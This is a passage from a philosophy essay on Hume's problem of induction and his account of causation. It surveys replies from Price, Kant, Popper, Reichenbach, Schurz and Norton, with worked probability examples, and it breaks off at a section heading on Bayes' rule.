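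Hume seems to say that the prince was right to disbelieve the reports but was not justified in being sure they were false. These claims are consistent if disbelieving means withholding belief, since a person can decline to accept a strange story from one traveller without being confident that it is untrue. On this reading, the prince reasons well if he asks for more witnesses but badly if he calls the ambassador a liar, as Locke's king did.

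The philosopher of science John Earman, in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), thinks Hume's distinction is a muddle. He notes that many commentators, starting with George Campbell in 1762, have found it specious. Solid water seems just as contrary to the prince's experience as a resurrection is to everyone else's. If the reply is that circumstances in Muscovy are different, Earman asks which circumstances count. No two cases are alike in every respect, so a rule that required all the circumstances to match would never apply. If only relevant circumstances count, people have to discover by induction which ones are relevant.

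This is a good objection to drawing a sharp line between what is contrary to experience and what lies outside it, but it is less damaging to Hume's advice, because the prince did have evidence about temperature. Earman points out that he must have seen vapour condense and molten metal harden on cooling. These cases gave him reason to take the report somewhat seriously and not to extend a record from hot countries to a Russian winter. So Hume overstates how far analogy counted against freezing, but he is right that the prince's record was weak evidence about severe cold. How weak it was depends on which differences in circumstances have mattered before.

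### Price's objection

Hume's friend Richard Price criticised Section 10 in his *Four Dissertations* (1767). He agreed that a long uniform record is a good reason to expect the same result next time, but denied that it makes an exception nearly impossible. Suppose a solid object of unknown shape has landed with the same face up in a million throws. Price thought it would very probably do so again on the next throw. In the part that Earman reprints, he added that there is not "the least probability" that it will never turn up another face.

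The difference is easy to calculate if we assume that, before the first throw, every possible tendency of the object to show that face, from never to always, is equally probable. Price took this assumption from Thomas Bayes, whose essay on probability he had arranged to publish. By what is now called the rule of succession, the chance of the same face on the next throw is then 1,000,001/1,000,002. But the chance that all of the next million throws show it is only 1,000,001/2,000,001, or about one half, and for longer runs the chance falls towards zero.

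These figures depend heavily on the assumption. Earman shows that if someone starts by giving even a small probability to the hypothesis that the object always lands the same way, a long enough run will make that hypothesis very probable. Price therefore goes too far in saying there is the greatest probability against a perfect record. But on either assumption the record leaves some chance of an exception, and the object is never more likely to land the same way every time than to do so next time. Physicists have observed vast numbers of protons and never seen one decay, but they allow for an exception and, as Earman notes, still spend money on looking for one.

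How much this hurts Hume depends on what he means by a "full proof" from uniform experience. Earman takes him to mean a probability of one. Someone that sure could never come to believe in an exception, since no later evidence could raise its probability above zero. But Hume also talks of weighing "proof against proof" (E 10.11), which makes little sense if both are certain, so he more likely means a very high degree of assurance. Earman answers that a miracle then differs from a merely surprising event only in degree. That seems right, and it weakens Hume's case against miracles more than his account of induction. Hume told Price that Price's way of putting the matter was "new and plausible and ingenious, and perhaps solid", but nobody knows whether he ever made up his mind about it.

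Price also argued that an event's improbability does not by itself discredit a report of it. People readily believe that ticket number 1,500 came first in a lottery, though the odds against it were enormous. They hesitate if the report names ticket number 1, which was just as likely to come first, because someone might have invented that result to make a better story. The prince could likewise have asked what the travellers would gain by making up their reports of ice.

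### Whether one habit can be more reasonable than another

If no argument supports custom, the clockmaker's conclusions may seem no more reasonable than a prejudice, since both come from habit and apply a general rule. In the *Treatise*, Hume describes people who have decided that no Irishman can be witty and who keep to this opinion even while one is entertaining them (T 1.3.13.7).

Hume cannot rank habits by how natural they are, because credulity is natural too. He observes that people enjoy surprise and wonder, which makes them readier to believe in marvels (E 10.16). His rules give him a better way to rank habits. Mattey, in *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, suggests that these are the general rules Hume had earlier attributed to wise people, in contrast to the hasty generalisations of the "vulgar". People find that some ways of drawing conclusions have often misled them and others have not,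 and they form habits of correcting their habits. Anyone who counts the witty Irishmen will give up the prejudice that the Irish have no wit. The habit of looking for relevant differences has a much better record. A Humean can call a belief reasonable when it fits the rules that have survived this sort of checking.

This would still be circular as a defence of induction, but judging which of two inductive habits is better doesn't require such a defence. Similarly, a person can correct one clock by comparing it with several others, even if none of them is perfect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also takes Hume's rules as a sign that he may have left induction some rational foundation, though not one in the faculty of reason.

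The answer does not work against someone who expects the future to reverse the past and takes each failure as a sign that the reversal is about to come. Hume can reply only that nobody is like this. People who have always found flame and heat together cannot help expecting heat when they see a flame, just as they cannot help loving someone who has been good to them (E 5.8). This fact about human beings gives the person who expects reversals no reason to change, as we should expect if Hume's argument in Section 4 is right.

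## What a cause is: constant conjunction and necessary connection

Someone who says that the frost burst a pipe usually means more than that the pipe burst after a frost. They mean that the frost made the pipe burst, and that in such cold it had to. Hume's copy principle requires him to find the impression from which this idea of necessary connection is copied. He admits in *Of the idea of necessary connexion* (T 1.3.14) that his answer is the "most violent" of all his paradoxes.

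### The search for an impression of necessity

Defining "necessity" in terms of "power", "force", "energy" or "efficacy" doesn't explain it, because these words all mean nearly the same thing. Locke thought that people get the idea of power by seeing new things happen in matter and reasoning that something must have the power to produce them. Hume replies that reasoning works with ideas people already have and cannot supply a new simple idea.

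In *Of the Idea of Necessary Connexion* (E 7), the *Enquiry*'s version of the argument, Hume looks first at bodies. Someone watching billiard balls sees one ball roll up to another and then the other roll away. Hume argues that they don't perceive any power in the first ball, because if they did, they could say what it would do before seeing a collision, and nobody can do that.

Hume argues that people do not perceive any power even in their own will, although they seem to feel it whenever they lift an arm. They learn only from experience that they can move their fingers but not their liver. If they perceived the power, they would know its limits without trying. Anatomy also shows that the will acts first on nerves and muscles, which people can use without knowing that they exist. And a man whose arm has just become paralysed feels as much in command when he tries to move it as a healthy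 man does.

The argument from the paralysed arm is the best of these, because the man feels that he has the power to move his arm when he doesn't. The argument from anatomy is weaker, since someone might perceive that one thing brings about another without perceiving the steps in between. Hume concedes that the sense of effort in pushing something heavy is part of the ordinary idea of power (E 7.15, note 13). But people ascribe power to things that make no effort, and they learn only from experience what an effort will achieve.

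The mind's command of its own ideas is no clearer. People can call up a thought without knowing how they do it, and they learn from experience that they do it less well when ill or after a large meal. The French philosopher Nicolas Malebranche had concluded that when one billiard ball touches another, God moves the second. Hume answers that people get their idea of God from reflecting on their own minds, so if they find no power there, they have no idea of God's power either.

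After seeing many collisions, a spectator expects the second ball to move as soon as the first approaches. Repetition has changed only the spectator, since the earlier collisions have not altered the balls and the hundredth looks just like the first. Hume says that people feel the mind pass from one thing to the other, and that this feeling is the impression from which the idea of necessary connection comes. He concludes that necessity belongs to the mind and not to the balls (T 1.3.14.22). People think they find it in the balls because the mind tends to "spread itself on external objects" (T 1.3.14.25).

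Hume says that habit "determines" the mind to make this passage. He sees that this could imply a real necessity in the mind, so he applies his account there too and holds that the sight of the first ball and the expectation are also just constantly conjoined (T 1.3.14.29). But then it is puzzling why this feeling should give anyone an idea of *necessity*. Kail, in *Hume on Efficient Causation*, suggests that habit has effects like those a real perception of necessity would have. Someone with such a perception could tell the effect from the cause alone and could not conceive of the cause without the effect. Similarly, someone with a strong habit expects the effect at once and finds it hard to imagine anything else.

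Hume's Scottish contemporary Thomas Reid objects to the premise, the copy principle, in *Essays on the Active Powers of the Human Mind* (1788). He argues that nobody has examined every simple idea, so the principle is an incomplete induction and should give way to exceptions. Hume instead uses it to dismiss exceptions, and the idea of power may be one. The complaint is fair, and Hume can only repeat his challenge to produce a case in which someone perceives a power. But the billiard-ball test does not need the copy principle. Even people born with an idea of power could not tell from the look of a ball what it would do, and this is what matters for prediction.

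### Two definitions of a cause

Hume ends the search with two definitions (T 1.3.14.31). In modern words they are:

1. A cause is an object that comes before another and next to it, where all objects like the first stand in the same relation to objects like the second.
2. A cause is an object that comes before another and next to it, where the idea of the first leads the mind to the idea of the second, and an impression of the first leads it to a livelier idea of the second.

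The *Enquiry* gives much the same pair but no longer requires the two objects to be next to each other (E 7.29).

The two definitions can pick out different cases. The moon raised tides on coasts where nobody lived, which fits only the first definition. People who expect every Irishman to be dull make an inference with no constant conjunction behind it, which fits only the second.

The philosopher Don Garrett reconciles the two definitions by imagining an ideal observer whose inferences follow all the true regularities and no others. The definitions agree for this observer, but only because the first definition determines what the observer should infer. Millican (2019), in *What Hume Really Thought about Causation*, argues that Hume was describing how people acquire the idea of a cause, and that constant conjunction takes precedence where the definitions disagree. This seems right because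 Hume's eight rules for finding causes would have little point if drawing an inference were enough to make something a cause.

In the *Enquiry* Hume restates the first definition as "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed" (E 7.29). This is a different claim, though he introduces it with "in other words". Suppose two members of a firing squad shoot a prisoner in the heart at the same moment. People shot in the heart always die, so each shot fits the first definition. But if either shooter had not fired, the other's shot would still have killed the prisoner, so neither shot fits the restatement.

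### Whether Hume believed in hidden powers

Galen Strawson and John Wright think Hume believed in real causal powers and denied only that people can understand them. The *Enquiry* mentions "secret powers" several times and says people are ignorant of how bodies act on each other, which suggests there is something to be ignorant of. In the *Treatise*, Hume allows that objects may have qualities "with which we are utterly unacquainted", and adds that calling these powers "will be of little consequence to the world" (T 1.3.14.27).

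Millican's main evidence against this reading is Hume's treatment of free will. Hume argues that human actions are as necessary as the motions of matter, because both show regularities and support inferences. He expects opponents to reply that matter has some stronger necessity, and he answers that they can have no idea of one. On Strawson's reading, Hume believes in this stronger necessity even though he tells his opponents they cannot think of it. Strawson's hidden power would also let anyone who knew it infer the effect with certainty and without experience. It would then be a contradiction for the effect not to follow, yet Hume says about thirty times that what people can conceive is possible. Millican takes the "secret powers" to be unknown factors, often measurable ones like momentum, that determine how things behave.

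Kail doubts that this covers everything Hume says about ignorance. Hume's main reason for claiming that we are ignorant is that nobody can infer an effect by thought alone, and a better microscope would not change that. Kail describes a more modest reading, on which the definitions limit what people can understand by causation but leave open whether there is more to it. The argument about free will is hard to reconcile with a belief that hidden powers exist, but it is reasonably consistent with leaving the question open. Either way, a power that nobody can detect does not help with prediction.

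### Kant's reply

Immanuel Kant wrote that remembering Hume had interrupted his "dogmatic slumber". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant and Hume on Causality* (2008), he agreed with Hume that the senses do not show necessity and that nobody can derive an effect from the idea of its cause. But he denied that the idea of necessity comes from habit. He thought the mind supplies the concept of cause, and that without that concept people could not experience an objective world.

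Kant's example is a stone in sunlight. An observer who says that the stone gets warm whenever the sun shines on it is reporting only a sequence of perceptions. To judge that the sun *warms* the stone is to claim that the warmth follows by a rule that holds for everyone and at all times, and Kant says the observer adds this rule.

Kant argues that people need causal rules to tell the order in which things happened, because perceptions come one after another even when the things perceived do not. Someone looking over a house sees the roof and then the door, though both were there all along. Someone watching a ship drift downstream also has one perception after another, but in this case the ship's positions do occur in that order. People can't distinguish the two cases by checking their perceptions against time itself, because they can't perceive time. Kant concludes that they can treat the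 ship's movement as a real event only by assuming that its later position follows from earlier conditions according to a rule. Everyone who experiences an event therefore already assumes that it has a cause.

P. F. Strawson, Galen's father, made a well-known objection to Kant's argument. If the ship moved downstream and the light reached the observer normally, the perceptions had to come in that order, but it does not follow that the ship had to move downstream. This looks like a gap, though Kant's defenders deny that he relies on that inference.

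Even if Kant's argument works, it establishes only that every event has some cause. It does not show that sunlight warms stones or that the next loaf will nourish, and Kant says that "experience must be added" to learn particular laws. Most twentieth-century commentators writing in English inferred that he agreed with Hume about these laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead interprets him as holding that a particular law, such as gravitation, also becomes necessary once it is placed under the general principles. But people still have to find the law by observation, in this case of the planets' orbits. A rule under which bread nourishes until next year and then stops would satisfy the principle that every event has a cause just as well as the rule people expect.

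Kant also overestimated what thought alone can establish. He tried to prove without relying on experience that gravity acts immediately across empty space, but physicists since Einstein have held that its effects travel at the speed of light.

### Regularities that are not causes

A Humean can therefore appeal only to regularities, which may not be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) sets out a simple theory based on Hume's first definition, without insisting that Hume held it. On this theory, event *c* causes event *e* if and only if *c* is next to *e* in space and time, *c* comes before *e*, and an event of *e*'s type follows every event of *c*'s type.

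Reid objected, in a passage Kail quotes, that on this view night causes day and day causes night. John Stuart Mill answered such cases by requiring that the regularity be a law of nature and not an accident. Day follows night only while the earth turns and the sun shines, and on a planet with one side always facing its star, the other side stays dark. So a Humean can treat the sequence as a by-product of wider regularities about rotation and light. This is a good reply, but it makes the theory of causes depend on an account of which regularities are laws.

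A falling barometer is harder to deal with. It falls before a storm because a drop in air pressure both moves the needle and brings the storm. J. L. Mackie improved on the simple theory by treating a cause as a necessary part of a set of conditions that together suffice for the effect, though other sets might also have produced it. A short circuit burns a house down only if there is oxygen and no sprinkler, and an arsonist could have done it instead. But the barometer still passes as a cause. To see why, suppose that pressure drops always bring storms, and let *B* be the barometer falling, *P* a drop in pressure, *K* someone turning the needle down by hand, *S* a storm, and *H* any other cause of storms. Then

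*B* ↔ *P* ∨ *K*, and *S* ↔ *P* ∨ *H*.

If the barometer falls and nobody has touched it, the pressure must have dropped, so a storm follows. It is therefore also true that

*S* ↔ (*B* ∧ ¬*K*) ∨ *P* ∨ *H*,

and the barometer appears in the list of conditions for a storm.

Michael Baumgartner, building on work by Gerd Graßhoff and Michael May, removes redundant conditions from the list. The list still covers every storm without (*B* ∧ ¬*K*), but without *P* it misses the storm on a day when the pressure drops and someone has also turned the needle down. He therefore keeps the pressure drop and removes the barometer. This ingenious method uses only facts about which events accompany which, but it works only if each effect has at least two alternative causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports a 2024 argument by Holger Andreas and Mario Günther that the theory cannot both define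 causation in non-causal terms and handle the standard test cases.

Some causal claims cover many cases, and others cover only one. *The Metaphysics of Causation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) gives examples of both: drowsy driving causes crashes, and a drought caused a particular famine. The claim that a meteor killed the dinosaurs is also about a single case. If "events of this type" means this impact alone, the regularity is trivial, and anything else that happened just beforehand could pass the test equally well. A Humean can break the story into steps that have happened elsewhere, as people do when they argue about such cases: dust blocks sunlight, plants die without light, and animals starve without plants. This still implies that whether the meteor killed the dinosaurs depends partly on what happens in other places and at other times, which a consistent Humean has to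 accept but many philosophers find hard to believe.

### What would have happened otherwise

In 1973 the American philosopher David Lewis developed the idea in Hume's restatement. On his analysis, *e* depends on *c* if *e* would not have occurred without *c*, and *c* causes *e* if a chain of such dependences leads from *c* to *e*. To judge what would have happened without *c*, we consider the situations without *c* that are most like the actual one. These keep the past the same until shortly before *c*. So if the barometer had not fallen, it would have been because the needle jammed, and the pressure would still have dropped and the storm would still have come. If giant mirrors had lit the dark side of the earth last night, the sun would still have risen. The dinosaurs, however, would have lived longer if the meteor had missed.

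These are the right answers, and Lewis can give them without appealing to necessary connections because he takes laws to be a kind of regularity. His analysis has trouble with backup causes. If two children throw stones at a bottle and the first stone breaks it, the bottle would still have broken without that stone, because the second would have broken it a moment later. Also, no one observes what would have happened. People have seen storms come when barometers were broken, and they infer by induction that this storm would have come too.

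Later writers such as James Woodward and Judea Pearl connect causes with interventions. Roughly, *X* causes *Y* if changing *X*, without affecting *Y* by any other route, would change *Y* or its probability. This cannot define causation in non-causal terms, since "changing" and "affecting" are causal words. But people can use it to decide what to test, and it fits Hume's remark that the sciences are useful because they teach us "how to control and regulate future events by their causes" (E 7.29).

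Now suppose a harbour's records show a less regular pattern over 100 days. The barometer fell on 20 days, and storms followed on 16 of them. Storms also came on 4 of the other 80 days. These records fit equally well with the hypothesis that air pressure both moves the needle and brings the storms, and with the hypothesis that the falling needle itself brings them.

| Chance of a storm | If pressure causes both | If the needle causes storms |
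|---|---|---|
| The needle falls by itself | 80% | 80% |
| Someone turns the needle down on a day picked at random | 20% | 80% |
| Someone holds the needle up on a day picked at random | 20% | 5% |

Turning the needle on a few dozen random days would settle whether it causes storms. Sometimes records are enough without an experiment. Papineau points out that the non-experimental sciences widely use statistical techniques to draw causal conclusions from probabilities. If the harbour master had logged the pressure separately, including on days when the barometer was faulty, the log would show storms following the pressure whatever the needle did.

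A sailor deciding whether to stay in port can rely on a barometer without knowing why it works. But if he carries it up a mountain, its reading will fall even in fine weather, because air pressure drops with height.

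## Attempts to justify induction

Philosophers who resist Hume's conclusion can reject a step of his argument or dispute what follows from it. Kant rejected the claim that thought alone can establish only truths whose denial is a contradiction. Some later writers argue from the mathematics of probability, and others hold that a law of nature is the best explanation of an observed regularity. Most other well-known replies involve rejecting the ban on circular arguments, the assumption that all inductive inferences depend on a single principle of uniformity, or the further premise that an inference is justified only if a chain of reasoning leads from its premises to its conclusion.

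### Using induction to defend induction

Most people would say they trust experience because it has served them well so far. Hume called this going in a circle, because no argument can support a principle that it assumes (step 8 of his argument). James Van Cleve and David Papineau reject this step. They agree that an argument is worthless if it is premise-circular, meaning that its conclusion is among its premises, as when someone argues that bread will always nourish because bread never fails to. But they defend rule-circular arguments, which use a rule of inference to conclude that the same rule is reliable.

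Norton, in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, reproduces Van Cleve's version of the inductive justification of induction. Its premise is that most of the inductions a person has drawn from true premises have had true conclusions. The person infers that most inductions from true premises, past and future, have true conclusions. The premise covers only past inductions, so a person can accept it without assuming the conclusion. The inference is itself inductive, but Van Cleve denies that the person must first know that induction is reliable. As an externalist, he thinks a belief can be justified by coming from a reliable process even if the believer cannot show that the process is reliable.

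Deduction seems to be in the same position. In a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts that *p* is true and that *p* implies *q*, but refuses to conclude that *q* is true. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, that if both of these are true then so is *q*, and the tortoise still refuses. Adding premises won't persuade someone who refuses to use the rule of inference. The comparison isn't perfect, though, because, as Gerhard Schurz points out in *The Impact of Meta-Induction* (2021), we can easily imagine a world in which induction fails but can hardly imagine one in which logic does.

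The American philosopher Wesley Salmon made the best-known objection to rule-circular arguments. He imagined someone who uses a crystal ball to find out whether crystal gazing works and concludes that it does. He also described counter-induction, the rule of expecting the opposite of what has usually happened, which can support itself in the same way.

| | Induction | Counter-induction |
|---|---|---|
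| Rule | Most observed cases went this way, so the next one will | Most observed cases went this way, so the next one won't |
| Past record | Mostly successful | Mostly unsuccessful |
| What follows by the rule | It will succeed next time | It will succeed next time |

Schurz concludes that rule-circular arguments have no value, since they can support rules that contradict each other. This goes a little too far. If inductions had mostly failed, inductive reasoning would have given people grounds to stop relying on induction, whereas counter-induction supports its own use only while it is failing. If counter-induction ever did well, it would predict its own failure.

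Papineau says his argument is "not supposed to do very much", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a consistency check for people who already trust induction. These modest descriptions are about right. Even the check is harder to pass than it looks, because Norton doubts that most untutored inductions succeed. People see patterns in random numbers, and they credit a remedy when they would have recovered anyway. Checking particular methods one by one is more useful.

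### Whether "reasonable" already includes induction

P. F. Strawson thought that asking for a justification of induction as a whole was confused. If someone asks whether a particular induction is justified, we can answer by finding out how many cases the person has observed and how varied the conditions were. Strawson compared this to asking whether an act is legal, which makes sense, whereas asking whether the whole legal system is legal does not, because there is no further law to judge it by. He held that proportioning belief to evidence is part of what "being reasonable" means, and that many favourable cases in varied conditions are part of what "strong evidence" means. On this view, an induction can be justified without the chain of reasoning that Hume looked for.

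Strawson is right about how people use these words. A patient who, because of a dream, refuses a treatment that has cured thousands of people is being unreasonable. But the meaning of "reasonable" has no effect on whether bread will nourish us tomorrow. Laurence BonJour objects that people want a reason to think their inductive conclusions are likely to be true, and Strawson does not offer one. Strawson grants that whether induction will keep succeeding is a separate question about the world, which is the question Hume was asking. The comparison with law leaves a similar question open, because people who can't sensibly ask whether a legal system is legal can still ask whether it keeps the peace.

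Ludwig Wittgenstein held that some principles are so basic that they need no supporting argument, and that all inquiry turns on them like a door on its hinges. Crispin Wright developed this into the view that people are entitled to rely on the uniformity principle without first arguing for it. Salmon complained that accepting unjustifiable postulates makes scientific method "a matter of faith". That complaint has some force, but everyone has to start from some assumption, and Wright states his openly.

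### Popper's science without induction

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that Hume's argument, which he preferred to state as a regress, was unanswerable. But he denied that this threatens science, because he thought scientists do not use induction. They make a bold conjecture, deduce a prediction from it and test the prediction. If the prediction is false, so is the conjecture, and this follows by deduction alone:

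If *T* is true, then *P* is true. *P* is false. Therefore *T* is false.

If the prediction is true, the conjecture survives the test, but Popper held that this does not make it more probable. He called a theory that has survived severe tests "well corroborated."

Salmon asked how such a theory can help people decide what to do next. Suppose a doctor has a patient with a fever. According to one theory, a certain drug cures the fever, and this theory has survived trials on thousands of patients. According to a second theory, a different drug cures it, but nobody has ever tried that drug. Neither theory has been refuted, so the doctor has no deductive reason to prefer either. Obviously she should use the first drug, and Popper can say that the first theory is better corroborated. But corroboration is a report on past trials. It gives her a reason to choose the first drug only if it is a guide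 to how the next patient will respond, and using it as a guide means relying on induction.

A refutation doesn't settle what to do either. If a third drug failed to cure somebody last year, then it doesn't always cure the fever, but that doesn't mean it will fail today. Engineers still design bridges with Newton's mechanics, although experiments have shown that it isn't exactly true. They rely on it because it has been accurate enough for bridges so far.

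Popper explained well how scientists criticise theories, and much of his account holds up despite Salmon's question. But Popper did not show how anyone could use a theory to make a decision without expecting the future to resemble the results of past tests.

### Reichenbach's bet

The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach also accepted that nobody can show induction to be reliable. He argued that people should use it anyway, because it will succeed if any method can. He compared it to operating on a gravely ill man when the doctor does not know whether the operation will save him but knows that nothing else could. The operation is justified, although nobody has a reason to believe it will work. Reichenbach called an inductive conclusion a "posit", something to bet on rather than believe.

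To prove his claim he needed a definite aim, and he chose finding the limit of a frequency. Let *fₙ* be the proportion of the first *n* loaves that nourish. This proportion has the limit *p* if it eventually comes as close to *p* as anyone likes, and stays there:

for every *ε* > 0 there is an *N* such that |*fₙ* − *p*| < *ε* for all *n* ≥ *N*.

Reichenbach's rule, often called the straight rule, is to take the observed proportion *fₙ* as the estimate of *p*. If the proportion has a limit, then by definition these estimates will eventually stay as close to it as anyone likes. This proof does not assume that nature is uniform. If there is no limit, no method can find it. Schurz gives an example of such a series: one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s, and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. The proportion of 1s at the end of successive runs is 1, 1/3, 5/7, 1/3, 21/31, and so on, and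 it never converges.

The proof does not give a value for *N*. Suppose the first million loaves nourish and every later loaf is poisonous. The limit is 0, but after a million loaves the straight rule gives an estimate of 1, and the estimate will not fall to 0.01 until there have been 100 million loaves. The estimate still converges to the limit, as Reichenbach guaranteed. But any finite record is compatible with every limit from 0 to 1, because the rest of the series is infinite and can outweigh it. So nobody can ever tell from the record whether enough loaves have been eaten for the estimate to be close. People have to decide whether to eat the next loaf after a finite number of loaves, and Reichenbach's guarantee does not cover the estimate at any finite number.

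The guarantee also covers too many rules. Suppose *k* of the first *n* loaves were nourishing. All three rules below converge to the limit if there is one, but their estimates after only ten loaves are very different.

| Estimate of the proportion that nourish | After 10 good loaves out of 10 | After 1,000,000 good loaves out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| *k*/*n* (the straight rule) | 100% | 100% |
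| (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) | 92% | 99.9999% |
| *k*/(*n* + 1000) | 1% | 99.9% |

Reichenbach recommended the straight rule because it was the easiest to use and, he thought, the least risky. But ease of use is no reason to expect an estimate to be accurate, and Schurz notes that there is no general proof that any one of these rules reaches the limit fastest.

Reichenbach sometimes aimed at successful prediction over finite periods instead. *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction* (Bakshi, 2025) sets out Reichenbach's argument that induction will do at least as well as any other method if the world is uniform, and that every method will fail if it is not. Salmon saw that the second claim is false. In a disorderly world, a soothsayer might foresee every toss of a coin, while induction gets only half of them right. Reichenbach answered that people would use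 induction to recognise the soothsayer's success, but he did not show that they could then do as well as the soothsayer.

### Schurz's weighted forecasts

Schurz has tried to prove what Reichenbach left unproved. He distinguishes object-induction, which is projecting patterns in events, from meta-induction, which is using the past success of prediction methods to decide how much to rely on each. A meta-inductivist needs to know only what a method predicts and how well it has done, not how it works, so the methods could include a soothsayer's predictions.

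In each round, every method predicts the next event with a number between 0 and 1. It scores 1 minus its error, so a perfect prediction scores 1. The meta-inductivist predicts a weighted average of the other predictions. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, sets the weights as follows. If there are *m* methods and a method has scored *S* points in total after *n* rounds, its weight is proportional to

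exp(*ηS*), where *η* = √(8 ln *m* / (*n* + 1)).

Suppose a harbour master has listened to two weather forecasters for 24 days, and one has scored 15 points and the other 9. With *m* = 2 and *n* = 24, *η* is about 0.47, and the weights are about 94.4% and 5.6%. If the better forecaster now gives an 80% chance of a storm and the other gives 20%, the harbour master's forecast is 0.944 × 80% + 0.056 × 20%, or about 77%.

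Schurz shows that copying whoever has done best can go badly wrong if forecasts fail because people follow them, as when investors rush into a tipped share and the price then crashes. In his simulation, four methods predicted wrongly whenever the imitator copied them. The imitator's success rate fell to zero, while the four methods averaged 3/4. A meta-inductivist who spread the weight among the four did as well as their average.

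Schurz's main result, which he takes from work in machine learning, is a limit on how far the meta-inductivist can fall behind. This shortfall is called regret. For any series of events whatever,

(success rate of the best method) − (success rate of the meta-inductivist) ≤ 1.77 × √(ln *m* / *n*).

With ten methods, the meta-inductivist's average score can fall below the best method's by at most about 0.27 after 100 rounds, 0.085 after 1,000 and 0.027 after 10,000. So if the best of ten forecasters averages 0.90 over 1,000 days, the meta-inductivist averages at least 0.815. With a thousand forecasters, the maximum shortfall after 1,000 days is still only 0.15. Schurz reports that the average loss in realistic tests is about a twentieth of these worst cases. The theorem requires a finite number of methods and an error measure for which the error of an average of two predictions is never greater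 than the average of their errors.

This is a much better guarantee than Reichenbach's because it holds after any number of rounds. It is consistent with the fact that every predictor can be beaten by some other one. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) gives a short proof of that fact for methods a computer could carry out. For any such method that assigns probabilities to 0 and 1, we can construct a series in which each event is one the method gave a probability of at most one half. The method never learns this series, but a rival that calculates the same series predicts it perfectly. Schurz avoids the difficulty by comparing the meta-inductivist only with methods whose predictions are available to it. If the rival is among them, the meta-inductivist will soon give it nearly all the weight.

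But a method can be nearly as good as the best one available and still be unreliable. If ten forecasters are predicting the tosses of a fair coin, they and the meta-inductivist will all score about 0.5 on average in the long run. If bread became poisonous tomorrow and no available method had predicted it, every method would fail and the theorem would still be true. The bound also applies only to the average over all rounds. After 1,000 successful rounds, a complete failure in the next lowers the average by only about 0.001, so the theorem does not establish whether the next loaf will be nourishing.

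To get from meta-induction back to ordinary induction, Schurz adds the observation that inductive methods have so far done better than soothsaying, guessing and other non-inductive methods, so a meta-inductivist should favour them now. He argues that this is not circular, because he has justified meta-induction by mathematics and not by its past success.

Sterkenburg has objected that this supports following induction only for now and only for the next prediction. Schurz accepts that the support is provisional, as is the evidence for any scientific theory. He has extended his method to predictions about the distant future, but he says it cannot justify laws meant to hold forever. Leah Henderson questions whether ordinary induction gets any support just because its predictions are close to the meta-inductivist's. Schurz (2023) replied that his argument needs only a weaker link between the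 two than the one she criticised.

Bakshi raises what seems to be a more serious problem. Many methods have the same record as induction but will disagree with it later. One such method predicts that bread will nourish until the end of this year and be poisonous afterwards. If this method and ordinary induction are the only two available, their equal records give them equal weights, and on New Year's Day the meta-inductivist will give the next loaf a 50% chance of nourishing. The theorem still holds, since the weights will soon shift to whichever method turns out to be right. But anyone who wants a confident forecast beforehand has to exclude the poison-predicting method, and its record gives no reason to do so.

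### Norton's local facts

John Norton (2003) thinks that these attempts fail because they defend a universal rule of induction, and there isn't one. In *A Material Theory of Induction*, he compares two inferences. A chemist finds that some samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C and concludes that all bismuth does. Someone else finds that some samples of wax melt at 91 °C and concludes that all wax does. The inferences have the same form, but the first is so secure that textbooks report melting points based on a few samples, and the second is weak.

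Norton explains the difference by chemistry. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties. "Wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, which can melt at different temperatures. The chemist's inference therefore rests on a fact about elements, and no such fact supports the inference about wax. Some elements are exceptions, such as sulphur, which has several forms with different melting points. One could try to repair the general rule by restricting it to uniform kinds of thing, but people would then need to know some chemistry to tell which kinds have a uniform melting point.

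Norton therefore rejects Hume's claim that every induction assumes the same uniformity principle (steps 1 and 7). If inductions do not all rely on a single rule, nobody has to use a rule to justify itself. Norton (2026) concludes in *small-e empiricism* that the standard forms of Hume's problem cannot be stated within his own theory.

One objection is that the fact about elements is itself a claim about untested samples, so it needs support too. John Worrall and Thomas Kelly raised this in 2010 by asking how induction could have begun. If people at first knew only particular facts, they had no general fact to justify their first generalisation. Norton answers that they could use a general hypothesis provisionally and look for evidence for it later. If they found none, they would have to give up the conclusions that depended on it.

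He adds that the facts of a mature science support each other in many directions, instead of each resting on a more general one. His example is the conservation of energy. In a lecture in the winter of 1862–63, the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz went through falling weights, springs, heat, chemical reactions and electricity, and found in each case that when one capacity for work disappeared, another replaced it. Separate experiments supported each result. After Einstein equated mass with energy, chemists' evidence for the conservation of mass also supported the conservation of energy, and vice versa.

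Such a network contains circles. Norton argues that a circle does harm only if it leads to a contradiction or leaves the matter undecided, and that in science further evidence usually resolves both problems. This is convincing when two theories disagree about an experiment that someone can do now, but less convincing against Hume. Helmholtz's evidence fits equally well with a theory on which energy is conserved only until next year, and people have to make predictions before next year's experiments can decide. Norton also writes that it is irrational to reject inductive support, because being rational just consists in following the dictates of reason, which inductive logic sets out. This is very close to Strawson's reply, and BonJour's objection applies to it as well.

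The theory is more useful for comparing inductions. Knowing what one candle maker's wax is made of would immediately help us predict how other waxes melt, while seeing more samples of it would help little. Such knowledge can also support a prediction about something new. Bakshi mentions Marie Curie's inference that radium chloride has the same crystalline form as barium chloride. On Norton's account, a known fact about crystals made this a good inference, even though there was not yet a record of successful predictions about radium.

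## Prior assumptions in probability and machine learning

Marie Curie could rely on what chemists already knew about crystals. Someone who knows less might hope to use the mathematics of probability to determine how strongly ten good loaves support the expectation that the eleventh will be good. In Hume's day, people used probability mainly to calculate what to expect from a known cause, such as a fair die. Induction needs the reverse calculation, from observed results to their unknown cause, and Thomas Bayes worked out how to do it, possibly in answer to Hume. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that Bayes had his solution by about 1749, the year after Hume's first *Enquiry* came out.

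### Bayes' rule and an urn

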